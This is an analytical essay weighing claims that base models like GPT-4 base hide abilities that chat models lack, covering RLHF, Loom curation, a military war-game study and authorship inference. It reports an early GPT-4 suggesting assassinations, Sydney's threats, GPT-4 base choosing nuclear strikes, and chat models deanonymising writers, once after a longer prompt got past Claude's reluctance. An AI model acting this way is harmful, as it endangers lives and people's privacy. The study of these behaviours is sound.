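# The claim that base models such as GPT-4 base hide far greater capabilities than chat models show

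## What is claimed, and about which model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in a text. Companies turn base models into chat models such as ChatGPT by further training them to answer as helpful assistants, and almost everyone who uses AI uses the chat version. A loose circle of writers and researchers around the pseudonymous janus (repligate on X) holds that this further training has a downside, and that base models are more capable and stranger than tests of chat models suggest. Their main example is GPT-4 base, the version of GPT-4 from before the further training, which OpenAI made available only to a few selected researchers. Some versions of the claim are stronger than others, and some of the evidence cited for it is about a model other than GPT-4 base.

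### Base models and chat models

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A base model's probabilities reflect only the text it was trained on, mostly web pages, books and code.

Given the prompt "How do I keep bread from going stale?", a chat model would return advice, such as using a paper bag and freezing whatever you won't eat in two days. A base model might do the same if its continuation resembles a cookery page. But it could just as easily continue with "I bake on Sundays and by Wednesday the loaf is a brick", since forum posts often open with a question like this, or with nine more questions, as in an FAQ. Nicholas Kees and janus point out in *Cyborgism* (2023) that correct answers are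 only a small fraction of the ways a document that starts with a question could continue. To get a good answer from a base model, the user has to write the opening of a document in which a good answer would plausibly come next.

Post-training, meaning all training after the text-prediction stage, removes most of this work. It usually begins with example dialogues for the model to imitate. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Under that penalty the ideal result has a simple form:

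π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π₀ the model before RLHF, r the reward model's score and β the strength of the penalty. RLHF multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Answers that raters like become more likely at the expense of the others, and an answer they dislike becomes rare but remains possible. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula explains why it is reasonable to think of a chat model as a narrowed base model, and why narrowing does not necessarily remove an ability.

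Some research supports this picture. *Represented but misread* (2026), a paper on what post-training changes, discusses the "superficial alignment hypothesis", on which a model gets nearly all its knowledge and skill from text prediction and post-training mostly teaches it a style of answering. This fits the finding that a few well-chosen examples, or a suitable prompt, can get much of a chat model's behaviour out of a base model. The hypothesis supports only part of the view held by janus's circle. If the two kinds of model share most of their abilities, a chat model may well conceal some of them, but the base model is unlikely to be a far greater intelligence. The hypothesis dates from 2023, before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers became a large part of post-training, so it may fit current chat models less well.

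### Why this circle prefers base models

*Janus*, a half-joking profile on the website of the pseudonymous essayist gwern, introduces janus as an alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend. janus first appeared in 2020 on the chat server of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and later helped found the AI safety company Conjecture. GPT-3 also came out in 2020 and, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, an introduction to a collection of janus's posts, wrote respectable poems with fairly little curation. janus used it through the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, then the only public way to use it, and was soon spending hours a day there. So janus developed intuitions about language models from a base model, two years before ChatGPT existed.

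The circle's theory comes from janus's essay "Simulators" (2022). On this view, a base model simulates whatever process would have produced the text so far, and has no goals or character of its own. Given the first half of a physicist's letter, it continues the letter by simulating some version of the physicist. A chat assistant is then one of a vast number of characters that the same network could produce.

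Kees and janus turned the simulator theory into a working method, cyborgism, in which a person closely steers a base model instead of delegating work to an assistant. Their standard tool is Loom, an interface that generates several continuations at once and lets the user pick which to extend. I think their most persuasive argument is about variance and does not depend on the simulator theory.

A company with a mass-market product needs even its worst answers to be acceptable, so it trains the model to vary less. A researcher who reads ten continuations and keeps only the best is better served by a model that is often poor and occasionally brilliant than by one that is always decent. *Cyborgism* concludes that fine-tuning and RLHF often end up "collapsing those abilities" and narrow what a user can get out of a model.

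They also had a safety motive. They thought it dangerous to turn language models into autonomous agents, and wanted people to supply the goals instead. They acknowledged that base models lose track of long texts, compound their own mistakes and drift away from reality, and that much of the evidence that cyborgism works was anecdotal. The post appeared in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the experience behind it comes from older models.

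### Three versions of the claim

The claim has at least three versions, from weakest to strongest:

1. Tests of chat models miss some of the abilities that language models have.

2. Base models are better than chat models at certain things, such as imitating a voice, producing varied text and inferring facts from context.

3. GPT-4 base is drastically more powerful than the public GPT-4, for a user who knows how to handle it.

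The claim about tests could be true even if base models had no advantage. *Truesight*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, gives a plausible mechanism. RLHF may have taught chat models that guessing at a stranger's background is rude. A tester who asks what the model can tell about an author would then get a polite refusal, which doesn't show whether the model could have guessed correctly. The post recommends making the model choose between fixed options, or reading the probabilities it assigns to each.

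gwern makes a related point about fine-tuning, the further training that OpenAI sells to customers. By gwern's account the service uses a light method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. If GPT-4 still fails at a task after such tuning, that puts at best a loose lower bound on what it can do. The logic here seems right: a success proves an ability, while a failure may only reflect weak elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. But the argument licenses no particular estimate of how much the tests miss.

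Kees, janus and gwern all apply the claim to particular skills. gwern argues from the training objective. The next words in a text depend strongly on who is writing, when, and for whom, so every clue about the author helps a base model predict them. Human raters want much the same good answer whoever is asking, and gwern thinks RLHF largely serves to remove that individuality. This version of the claim allows that chat models may be better at other things, such as following instructions and staying on task. It is also the easiest of the three versions to test, because each skill can be tested separately. At least one of the skills, identifying an author, survives post-training to some degree, since *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that current frontier models can do it from a single text.

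The clearest statement of the strongest version comes from a LessWrong user called mishka, who wrote in November 2023 that it "potentially might be" that GPT-4 base is "drastically more powerful" than the RLHF-tuned model if one handles it right. mishka suggested this tentatively while asking people with access for their impressions, and was extrapolating from janus's earlier writing about the damage that RLHF does. The claim is also very hard to refute because it depends on handling the model right, so a believer can blame any disappointing session on poor prompting.

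janus answered mishka at length, and sounded more confident, calling GPT-4 base "unambiguously qualitatively much more intelligent" than code-davinci-002. But code-davinci-002 is also a base model, from the earlier GPT-3.5 generation. One would expect GPT-4 to beat it with or without post-training, so the remark tells us about progress between generations and very little about what RLHF hides. gwern asked whether janus had used the public GPT-4 enough to compare the two. janus said yes, but did not go on to make the comparison in that exchange.

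### Who could use GPT-4 base

Few people could check these claims, because OpenAI gave access to GPT-4 base selectively, for research. In *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023), OpenAI labelled its Completions API as legacy and said it had no plans to release new models there publicly. This API takes a text and returns a continuation, which is the natural way to use a base model. OpenAI still publicly offered babbage-002 and davinci-002, two small successors to the GPT-3 base models.

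People with access to the model could not freely share its outputs. When janus described it in November 2023, OpenAI had not yet given permission, and janus blanked out the passage meant to show how good the writing was, so readers could not judge it for themselves. gwern estimated in 2024 that janus and perhaps two others had direct access. These users were few, mostly knew each other's work, and shared a theory of what base models are, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

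It is unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI can still use GPT-4 base. OpenAI's November 2026 list of coming shutdowns does not include it, but OpenAI never offered the model generally, so the omission is little evidence that it is still available. OpenAI has also been retiring the models most useful for comparison. Its *Deprecations* page records that the March 2023 version of the GPT-4 chat model was shut down in March 2026, and gives shutdown dates of 28 September for babbage-002 and davinci-002 and 23 October for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Some customers may be able to arrange private access after a shutdown. Everyone else can no longer test GPT-4 before and after post-training side by side, even if OpenAI opens access to the base model.

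Researchers can run such tests on other models. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, in both base and chat-tuned form, so anyone with enough hardware can compare the two. Hardware is a real constraint, though. One LessWrong user roughly calculated that fully retraining a model of that size takes at least a hundred of Nvidia's H100 processors. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released base weights for larger models, DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and Kimi K2 in July 2025.

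OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss family in August 2025 as finished reasoning models. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* describes how, within two weeks, the researcher Jack Morris reworked the smaller one into something that behaves like a base model, with less constrained output. His version is a reconstruction and may differ from the network that OpenAI had before post-training. Evidence from all these models can help settle the claims about tests and about particular skills, but it can only make the claim about GPT-4 base more or less plausible.

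### Evidence that concerns other models

Little information came out about GPT-4 base, so people relied on stories about related models. The most detailed is from Nathan Labenz, one of the outside testers, or red-teamers, whom OpenAI recruited before GPT-4's release. Labenz worked on one of these models for two months, by his account 80 hours a week, and found it close to human experts on many routine tasks but short of "Eureka" moments. He also found it totally amoral. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating specific leaders in the field, whom it named.

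gwern offered this account in answer to mishka's question about GPT-4 base. But Labenz himself describes the model as highly RLHF-tuned, in a version trained to be "purely helpful". Its willingness to help with anything was therefore a product of post-training, or at least of post-training that rewarded helpfulness and did not yet penalise harm. What Labenz saw change later, when OpenAI supplied a version meant to refuse unsafe requests, was the difference between two tuned models.

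OpenAI staff gave a reporter similar recollections of early GPT-4, but it is harder to tell which version of the model they were describing. They said it mirrored its user's mood and had not yet gone through the final round of human ratings, which suggests an early stage. They also said it would readily restate its instructions until the user understood, which sounds more like an assistant than a model that continues documents.

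Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, alarmed users in February 2023 with threats and declarations of love. gwern has argued that Microsoft built it on a partly trained snapshot of GPT-4 that had barely been tuned. If so, Sydney would be the closest thing to GPT-4 base that the public ever used, but gwern notes that this conflicts with a New Yorker account of how Microsoft prepared the model. janus thought Bing had "fractured" from the base model under a bad reinforcement signal, which also implies some tuning. Even if gwern is right, Sydney was a chat product with a role to play, so its outbursts cannot show what GPT-4 base would have written without one.

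The base model code-davinci-002 wrote the poems in *I Am Code*, a book published in 2023. The Pulitzer Prize winner Sharon Olds said they were good enough to get their author waitlisted for a graduate writing programme. Her comment is fair evidence for the claim about particular skills, since it concerns a base model's voice, but it isn't evidence about GPT-4.

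## What users of GPT-4 base reported, and what their own choices added

The fullest public account of GPT-4 base is janus's November 2023 answer to mishka, compiled mostly from Discord messages, some of them written after a first substantial session with the model. janus admired its writing but found the model hard to handle. Both impressions came from working in Loom, an interface for generating several continuations and choosing among them, so part of the writing's quality came from janus's choices.

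### A much better base model

In that first session janus gave the model assignment instructions and the beginning of a text about language models, and added a paragraph to steer it. The model continued in an imitation of janus's voice. At each step janus looked at four continuations. Often all four were technically correct and insightful, and janus was mostly choosing a direction. GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 had produced a lot of nonsense on technical subjects. GPT-4 base still made mistakes, but they looked more like typos or wrong facts than confused ideas. The improvement over code-davinci-002 felt much bigger to janus than code-davinci-002's improvement over GPT-3.

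Chat GPT-4, which could also follow a technical argument, is again missing from the comparison.

janus also reported that the model worked out the core ideas of "Simulators" from a description of GPT models and an imitation of janus's voice. The model had probably not read the essay, because most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021 and "Simulators" came out a year later. But janus knew the essay's argument and had a plan for the text. A continuation that came near one of its ideas would have stood out, and choosing it made more of the same likely. Older base models had reached the same ideas too, with more steering and mostly in metaphor.

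In *Language Ex Machina*, an earlier text written with a GPT model, janus says that generating its many branches helped form ideas central to "Simulators". Model output that janus had picked therefore helped shape the essay before GPT-4 base appeared to rediscover it, so the rediscovery is less independent than it sounds. It would be more convincing if someone who had never read the essay had picked the continuations.

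The imitation of janus's voice was good, but only when janus selected strictly. When janus was less strict, the text drifted, on some branches towards continental philosophy. There were some lines janus found too poetic to reject, and the finished piece meandered more than planned.

janus had used the model deeply in an open-ended way only twice, and thought that neither session had come near its best. The claim that GPT-4 base has a much higher ceiling than older models is therefore partly a guess about sessions that had not happened yet.

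### Scolding and ominous warnings

GPT-4 base was also less forgiving than its predecessors. After a passage that was not fully coherent, it commonly generated text scolding the user for letting it write such gibberish, followed by the marker that ends a document. At other times it generated what janus called "ominous warnings" that the user was playing with cursed technology that understood itself, that Loom was going to end the world, or that anyone who kept reading would turn into "an empty nightmare".

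Text prediction can explain much of this without any distress or awareness in the model. Garbled text on the web often has an annoyed comment underneath. A story about a language model that may be waking up resembles a horror story, and horror stories contain warnings. janus's selection of passages probably also contributed. janus had noticed that texts written in Loom soon start to describe themselves and Loom, and that this happened faster with GPT-4 base than with earlier models. janus also acknowledged that passages leading that way often suited a taste for interesting and consistent writing. In the first session, where janus was trying to keep to a plan, the model never openly presented itself as the speaker.

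Selection is a poor explanation for the scolding, since few people want a text they are working on to stop. janus said that other base models were more tolerant of flaws, which, if true, would be a real difference between the models. But janus gave no count and admitted to usually skipping empty branches.

### How much a choice in Loom adds

Loom organizes writing as a tree. The user supplies an opening, and the model generates several continuations of it; janus asked for four, each 100 tokens long. The user picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the model generates another set of continuations from there. Rejected continuations stay in the tree, and the user can return to them later or start a new branch from the middle of a passage. The idea dates from the time of GPT-3, when *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described language models as "multiverse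 generators".

At 100 tokens a step, a user makes 20 choices to produce a text of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Each choice among four options adds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so the user adds at most 40 bits in total. This is equivalent to picking one path out of 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

Someone who picked branches by rolling dice would also have followed one path in a trillion, so that figure doesn't measure how much the user's choices added. It is more useful to ask how often the model would have written 20 good passages in a row without anyone choosing. If a share p of its continuations are good enough to build on, and each passage is independent of the last, that probability is p²⁰. The probability that at least one of four continuations is good is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

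| Share of continuations good enough to build on | Chance that a group of four contains one | Chance of 20 good passages in a row without selection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 50% | 94% | 1 in 1 million |
| 62.5% | 98% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 1 in 8 |

janus's own report suggests which row applies. More than half of the rejected branches and cut-off pieces were good enough for janus to bookmark. Counting the branch that janus kept, at least two and a half of every four continuations passed, which is the 62.5% row. On those figures janus's choices made a great difference to the text as a whole, even though most individual passages were fine without them. A bookmark was a low bar, though. It meant only that someone might want to do something with the text one day. And passages are not really independent, because by janus's account one incoherent stretch spoils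 what follows. Both problems make the unaided model look better than it probably was.

The 40-bit figure can also understate the person's contribution. janus often kept only part of a continuation and branched from the middle. If janus kept 50 tokens on average, the same text took 40 choices and up to 80 bits, and deciding where to cut added more. Counting only the choices that led to the final text also leaves out every branch that the user explored and abandoned.

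The prompt matters even more. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. At that rate, the extra paragraph janus wrote to steer the model in a good direction could hold several hundred bits, many times more than all the choices that followed.

In other ways 40 bits is too high. Even a user who always picks the best of four continuations by a fixed standard shifts the text by only 2 − ¾ log₂ e ≈ 0.92 bits a step, averaged over the continuations the user keeps, or about 18 bits for the whole text. The average is below two bits because only a continuation at the very top of the model's range becomes four times as likely to appear, while one in the middle becomes half as likely. At Shannon's rate, the text contains roughly 9,000 bits, so nearly all the wording comes from the model, and the person mostly supplies direction and quality control.

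janus's failures are informative here. With older base models, janus could nearly always reach a chosen outcome by selection alone. With GPT-4 base this sometimes didn't work, because the model held to its own reading of the text and ignored stray evidence against it. So selection had less power over this model than over the ones before it, which is some reason to credit the model with the content.

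With GPT-3, janus often published a count of selection bits alongside a text, but readers got neither for the GPT-4 base session. gwern asked whether janus had tried best-of sampling, in which software generates several continuations and keeps the one the model rates as most probable. gwern had found that it improved GPT-3 a lot. It would also make a good control because no person does the selecting. If texts chosen that way, or at random, were nearly as good as janus's, then most of the quality of janus's texts would be due to the model.

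gwern doesn't think that human selection makes a result worthless. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, gwern argues that AI output becomes worth reading only through brute-force search, careful prompting and rigorous curation. That is sensible advice for a writer. For anyone measuring a model, it means that the most impressive samples are usually the ones to which people added most.

### Sensitive prompts and failed prompts

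janus found GPT-4 base even more sensitive to its prompt than earlier base models. An older model could pick up the poetry in a text and carry on even if parts of it made little sense. GPT-4 base seemed to need nearly every word to contribute to a coherent whole, and only then did it write at its best. Given a dull opening it stayed dull. An inconsistency that the text did not explain tended to derail it. This made it hard to start from a mediocre opening and improve it in Loom, the way users had worked with older models. Another user, Gaspode, had the same impression: code-davinci-002 glossed over contradictions or worked them into a more surreal story, and GPT-4 base did neither.

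gwern suggested an explanation. A stronger model, trained on more and better text, infers more from each detail, including details that the writer never meant to put there. A careless phrase then counts as evidence that the author is careless, and the model continues accordingly. This is plausible, and it would make the sensitivity a by-product of ability. But a model can also be sensitive because it is brittle, and from a bad continuation alone a user cannot tell which is the case.

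gwern has long treated prompting as a skill; *GPT 3*, gwern's collection of that model's creative writing, comes with advice on prompts and common errors. gwern treats a few failed prompts like failed fine-tuning, as no proof that a model lacks an ability.

A failed test can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability, depending on how good the tester is. If a tester's methods bring out an ability nine times in ten when a model has it, one failure should raise someone's confidence that the ability is missing from 50% to about 91%. If the methods work only one time in ten, the same failure should raise it to only about 53%. gwern's warning applies to the second tester, and probably applied to most people who tried GPT-4 base, because hardly anyone had practised on it.

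The same reasoning limits what believers can claim. Anyone who says that no failure counts is in effect saying that success is rare even when the ability is present. That may be true of GPT-4 base, but then all the support has to come from successes that other people can examine. It also matters whether people judge a prompt before or after they see the output, because if a prompt counts as coherent only once the output turns out well, then "coherent prompts give good output" is true by definition.

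janus's claim about coherence could be tested with access to both models. A researcher would take twenty well-written openings, insert an unexplained contradiction into a copy of each, and have GPT-4 base and code-davinci-002 continue all forty. Raters would score the continuations without knowing which model or opening produced them. If janus is right, the contradictions should cost GPT-4 base more, and it should win by the widest margin on the clean openings. Adding chat GPT-4 would turn this into a test of what post-training hides.

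### Some jokes and a story

A few samples that probably come from GPT-4 base reached the public through the humorist Simon Rich, one of the friends behind *I Am Code*. Rich said on the radio programme This American Life in May 2024 that a friend at OpenAI had begun sending him jokes in the style of the satirical newspaper The Onion, written by a newer model that the public could not use. They included "Man killed by train had a lot on his mind" and "Girlfriend loves you for who you pretended to be." Rich thought some of the jokes were good enough for The Onion.

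gwern at first identified the model by elimination: the ChatGPT models could hardly have written those lines, and GPT-4 base was the obvious unreleased candidate. Another reader then found an essay that Rich had published in Time in August 2023, which called the model "base4". That makes the attribution fairly secure. The essay also included a short story in which a hole opens in an office floor and grows all day. Colleagues hustle around it, someone rearranges the furniture, and the people whose cubicles were closest end up working from home.

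The jokes are good, but they went through several rounds of selection. The friend chose which ones to send, Rich chose which to read out, and the programme's producers chose which to broadcast. Nobody has said how many headlines the model wrote. If one in a hundred survived, each carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of selection in about a dozen tokens, nearly 30 times as much per token as janus's two bits per hundred tokens. Even a very uneven model can look brilliant with that much selection. The model was probably also trained on a good deal of The Onion, so the headlines would need to be checked against its archive before anyone called them original.

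The story is better evidence than the jokes because it keeps one deadpan premise going from sentence to sentence, which can't be achieved by picking out a lucky line. But there is no chat GPT-4 output, made with the same prompt and number of attempts, to compare with either the jokes or the story. gwern may well be right that a chat model couldn't have written them, but that is an experienced reader's impression.

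### GPT-4 base in a war game

Researchers outside janus's circle compared GPT-4 base with chat GPT-4 directly, on a very different task. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran simulations in which a single language model controlled the foreign policy of eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country's agent wrote down private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences for the next turn. The researchers ran ten simulations per model from each of three starting points: a neutral one, one after an invasion, and one after a cyberattack.

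GPT-4 base used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. Chat GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them in any scenario, while GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 did in roughly 0.2% of their actions. From the neutral start, a further 5.7% of GPT-4 base's actions were violent but not nuclear, while chat GPT-4 took no such actions. GPT-4 base's reasoning could be alarmingly thin. It once justified a nuclear attack by saying that many countries had nuclear weapons and concluding, "We have it! Let's use it."

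These numbers are very weak evidence of ability, because Rivera and colleagues scored how far the models escalated and did not score how well they played. An agent choosing at random from 27 actions would pick one of any given pair 7.4% of the time, so a rate near 7% is about what random choice would produce from a list with a couple of nuclear options. The rate also barely changed between scenarios, at 7.1% from the neutral start, 7.1% after an invasion and 6.7% after a cyberattack, whereas a shrewd strategist would presumably consider whether a war had already begun. About a fifth of the model's actions were messages, so it was not choosing entirely at random, but nothing in these results suggests a hidden talent for strategy.

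The researchers had expected the base model to be erratic, and attributed its behaviour to its lack of training in safety and in following instructions. The set-up suited it badly, because the prompt was a long list of instructions that required an answer in a fixed data format, and models learn to handle such requests in post-training. The researchers also left out the record of past actions to fit the model's shorter context window, although the prompt variations they tried did not significantly change their results. janus could fairly object that this set-up would not show GPT-4 base at its best.

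The gap between 7% and zero shows that post-training greatly changed how GPT-4 behaved when given the same job. It doesn't show whether chat GPT-4 avoided nuclear war because it had learned caution or because it had learned to take instructions seriously. Giving the base model a few worked examples of sensible turns would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

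## Inferring who wrote a text

A guess about an author is easier to score than a piece of writing, because the guess is either right or wrong. janus's circle calls a model's ability to infer who wrote a text, and other facts about its origin, from the text alone "truesight". Chat models turned out to have a good deal of truesight, although it is the skill most often cited as something GPT-4 base had and they lacked.

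### Why text prediction rewards guessing the author

gwern's argument that clues about the author help with prediction has a simple mathematical form. An ideal prediction is an average over all possible authors:

P(next word | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) · P(next word | text, a)

Here a is an author, P(a | text) is the probability of that author given the words so far, and the last factor is the probability that this author would write the next word. Training rewards a language model for anything that approximates this calculation, although nobody programs it in.

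Many weak clues can together be strong evidence of who wrote a text. Suppose each word of a passage is on average 5% more likely to come from one writer than from another. After 125 words, the evidence favours the first writer by 1.05¹²⁵, or about 445 to 1, though a human reader might have noticed nothing. But the model has to multiply this ratio by the odds it started with. If the second writer is a thousand times as common in the training data, the second writer is still the better guess. Even an ideal predictor would therefore often mistake obscure writers for famous ones who resemble them.

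Training against made-up answers, as well as the politeness that *Truesight* blames, could lead a chat model to withhold its guess. An assistant that names an author with a 6% chance of being the right one will be wrong 94% of the time, so the training discourages that answer. A base model will still write the name in about six of every hundred continuations.

### Two stories and a test

Two stories about GPT-4 base made truesight widely known. In one, Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, tried to use the model as a writing assistant by setting up a simulated conversation about a draft. The simulated character kept insisting that Drexler had written the draft. In the other, a fairly well-known Haskell programmer prompted the model with two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds, it produced a link containing her name to the repository where she kept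 her drafts.

Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation organisation METR, asked about records of these incidents. janus did not know whether anyone could recover them, and offered a test instead. janus took one comment by gwern and one by Barnes from the same LessWrong discussion, pasted each into a prompt without its author's name, and added "- comment by". The model's next-token probabilities then show which names it is most likely to produce.

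On gwern's comment, GPT-4 base gave a probability of 84.6% to "gw" and 7.5% to "G", about 92% in total. These nearly always continue as "gwern" and "Gwern". On Barnes's comment, it gave "Beth" about 6%, behind "adam", "ev" and "Daniel". janus ran the same prompts on davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff. The table counts only the "gw" spelling for gwern.

| Name and comment | GPT-4 base | davinci-002 |
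|---|---|---|
| gwern, on gwern's comment | 84.6% | 1.3% |
| gwern, on Barnes's comment | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Barnes, on her own comment | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Barnes, on gwern's comment | 0.005% | 0.003% |

A 6% probability looks unimpressive until one compares the two comments. janus subtracted the natural logarithms of the probabilities for "Beth", which gives the information gained in units called nats:

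ln P(Beth | Barnes's comment) − ln P(Beth | gwern's comment) = −2.84 − (−9.84) = 7.0

Seven nats correspond to a factor of about 1,098, so GPT-4 base assigned Barnes a probability about 1,098 times higher for her own comment than for gwern's. This figure is somewhat inflated because gwern's comment was so recognisable that only 8% of the probability was left for everyone else. With gwern excluded, Barnes's share of the remaining probability is about 90 times higher for her own comment, which is still strong evidence that the model detected something about her. For davinci-002, janus's original comparison gives a factor of only four.

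GPT-4 base also assigned the correct names more probability than davinci-002 did, about 66 times more for gwern and 576 times more for Barnes. The smaller factor for gwern doesn't indicate a smaller improvement, because davinci-002 already assigned "gw" 1.3%, and even a perfect model could have assigned it only 78 times more. But both are base models, as in janus's comparison with code-davinci-002, so these gains are not evidence about post-training.

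### Whether chat models could do the same

Replies in the same discussion weakened the case. One commenter pointed out that gwern has more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong, which makes him unusually easy to identify. The commenter had also tested GPT-3 on new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers, and estimated that it named the right author about 10% of the time, after roughly allowing for tweets that mentioned the author's own name or organisation. janus accepted that much of the identification came from the topic. Few people write detailed and shrewd comments about language models without sounding like academics, so a model that recognises the topic has only a handful of candidates left.

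Chat models could also name gwern. One commenter got the right name from ChatGPT with a prompt that asked it to complete a quotation, after two other prompts had failed. Another tried the public chat version of GPT-4 ten times through OpenAI's API and got gwern every time. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model post-trained to follow instructions, named gwern nine times out of ten and Wei Dai, another well-known LessWrong writer, once. These are repeated draws on a single comment, so they don't show how often either model would succeed with other authors. A model that gives gwern a 92% probability would also name gwern in all ten draws 43% of the time. The results on this comment therefore show no sign that GPT-4 base had an advantage over the chat version.

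gwern replied that chat models still have a problem with less famous authors. They tend to fall back on a few big names, which he regarded as a case of mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few typical answers. For Barnes's comment, ChatGPT-4 suggested Eliezer Yudkowsky, Timnit Gebru, Sam Altman or Greg Brockman, and then Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. Several of these write nothing like a LessWrong commenter, so the prior odds of an ideal predictor can't explain the list.

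Claude did better. Its first list for Barnes's comment was Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Evan Hubinger, Andrew Critch and Daniel Ziegler, two of whom had worked at METR or the organisation it came from. Its later lists included more famous names, such as Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Arun Jose, who collected these guesses, thought Claude's might be better than those of GPT-4 base if Barnes herself was left out of the comparison. But neither chat model included her in any list, while GPT-4 base ranked her first name fourth.

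So the claim mostly fails for prominent authors. For lesser-known ones, GPT-4 base may well have had an advantage over chat GPT-4, but the evidence is one comment by one person, and the chat model's answers clearly depended on the prompt. With the prompt Jose used, ChatGPT-4 also failed to identify gwern, and named Gebru, Emily Bender and LeCun instead. Running the ten-try test on Barnes's comment would have been more informative than running it on gwern's.

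The base model's guesses were not always good either. One user pasted in a personal essay and had GPT-4 base write a follow-up post listing the author's beliefs. The list included several unusual beliefs that the user held and thought the essay had not revealed. But it also included beliefs the user did not hold, and the model's continuations missed the user's main interest, AI.

### Reading probabilities instead of asking

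janus read the base model's probabilities directly, while most people simply asked the chat models for a name. That difference in method could produce a gap even if the models were equally good. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 study prompted by janus's test, shows how much one can get from a chat model by reading its probabilities. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo about 300 words per person from old dating profiles, asked a question with fixed answers, and read off the probability of each answer.

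The model identified the author's gender correctly 86% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 50%. It also beat this baseline on education (79% against 56%) and ethnicity (82% against 60%), but fell below it on sexual orientation. The researchers had removed profiles containing words that gave away the author's gender, but this made little difference. A fairly weak chat model could therefore infer quite a lot about strangers, though inferring these traits is much easier than working out who someone is.

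Other researchers have turned the probabilities into a way of identifying authors. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, first had a model rewrite each text in a neutral style. They then showed a second model one text by a candidate author next to its neutral version, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measured how well it predicted the original wording:

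score = log P(t₂ | N(t₂), t₁, N(t₁))

t₁ is the candidate's text, t₂ is the disputed text, and N is the neutral rewrite. The score rises if the candidate's style helps the model predict the disputed text. On one set of English fan fiction, this method picked the right author from a list of candidates 89% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model and 72% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model. It also clearly beat asking models of similar size whether two texts had the same author. This supports the weakest version of the claim, that asking a model ordinary questions misses some of its abilities, but the comparison is between methods, so it does not isolate the effect of post-training.

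*Represented but misread* isolates the effect of post-training on a simpler question, whether a human or an AI wrote a text. It compares six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions on German texts. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often favored the wrong label. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34. This measure is the number of standard deviations between human and AI texts in the evidence behind the answers.

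That is some of the best evidence that post-training can hide an inference about authorship. But the base models also answered badly, so switching to one would not have been enough to recover what the classifiers found. The effect of post-training also depends on the task. It corrected answers that several base models had got wrong about whether a negated statement is true.

### Chat models that name authors

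janus told Barnes that GPT-5 would "zero in on you", because truesight was improving quickly with scale and a shaky ability in one generation often becomes a reliable one in the next. Outsiders cannot repeat the test as janus ran it, since OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-5. A newer model may also have trained on the discussion itself, where Barnes's name appears beside her comment. The general prediction held up well, however, and it held up in chat models.

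In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7, a chat model from Anthropic, could recognise her unpublished writing. She gave it 125 words from a draft column about a Ukrainian television series, and it named her. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Claude also named her from a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay written 15 years earlier, though the essay required a longer prompt to get past Claude's reluctance. She got the same result for the column through the API and on a friend's computer, so her account details are an unlikely explanation.

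Others had mixed results:

- Jeff Kaufman, in *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), got his name from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on each of three short passages. All three failed on his college application drafts from 2003.

- The columnist Megan McArdle, whom Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes, found that Claude needed 1,441 words of an old romance novel and 1,132 of a science fiction novel, both unpublished.

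- Werdmüller, in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, was named from an essay on his usual subjects but not from his fiction.

- Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a success by Tom Chivers with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have trained on the book.

gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists further cases, including the writers Linch and Olli Järviniemi with Opus 4.7 and a later one with Claude Fable.

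Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argues that Claude mostly matches a text to the best-known writer in its niche. Piper's tests partly support this. Claude failed to name friends of hers who publish little, and in one case named Piper instead. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on LessWrong, found that Claude gave his name when he had asked only for the author's native language. But another Finn from the same community said that Claude kept attributing his writing to Sotala.

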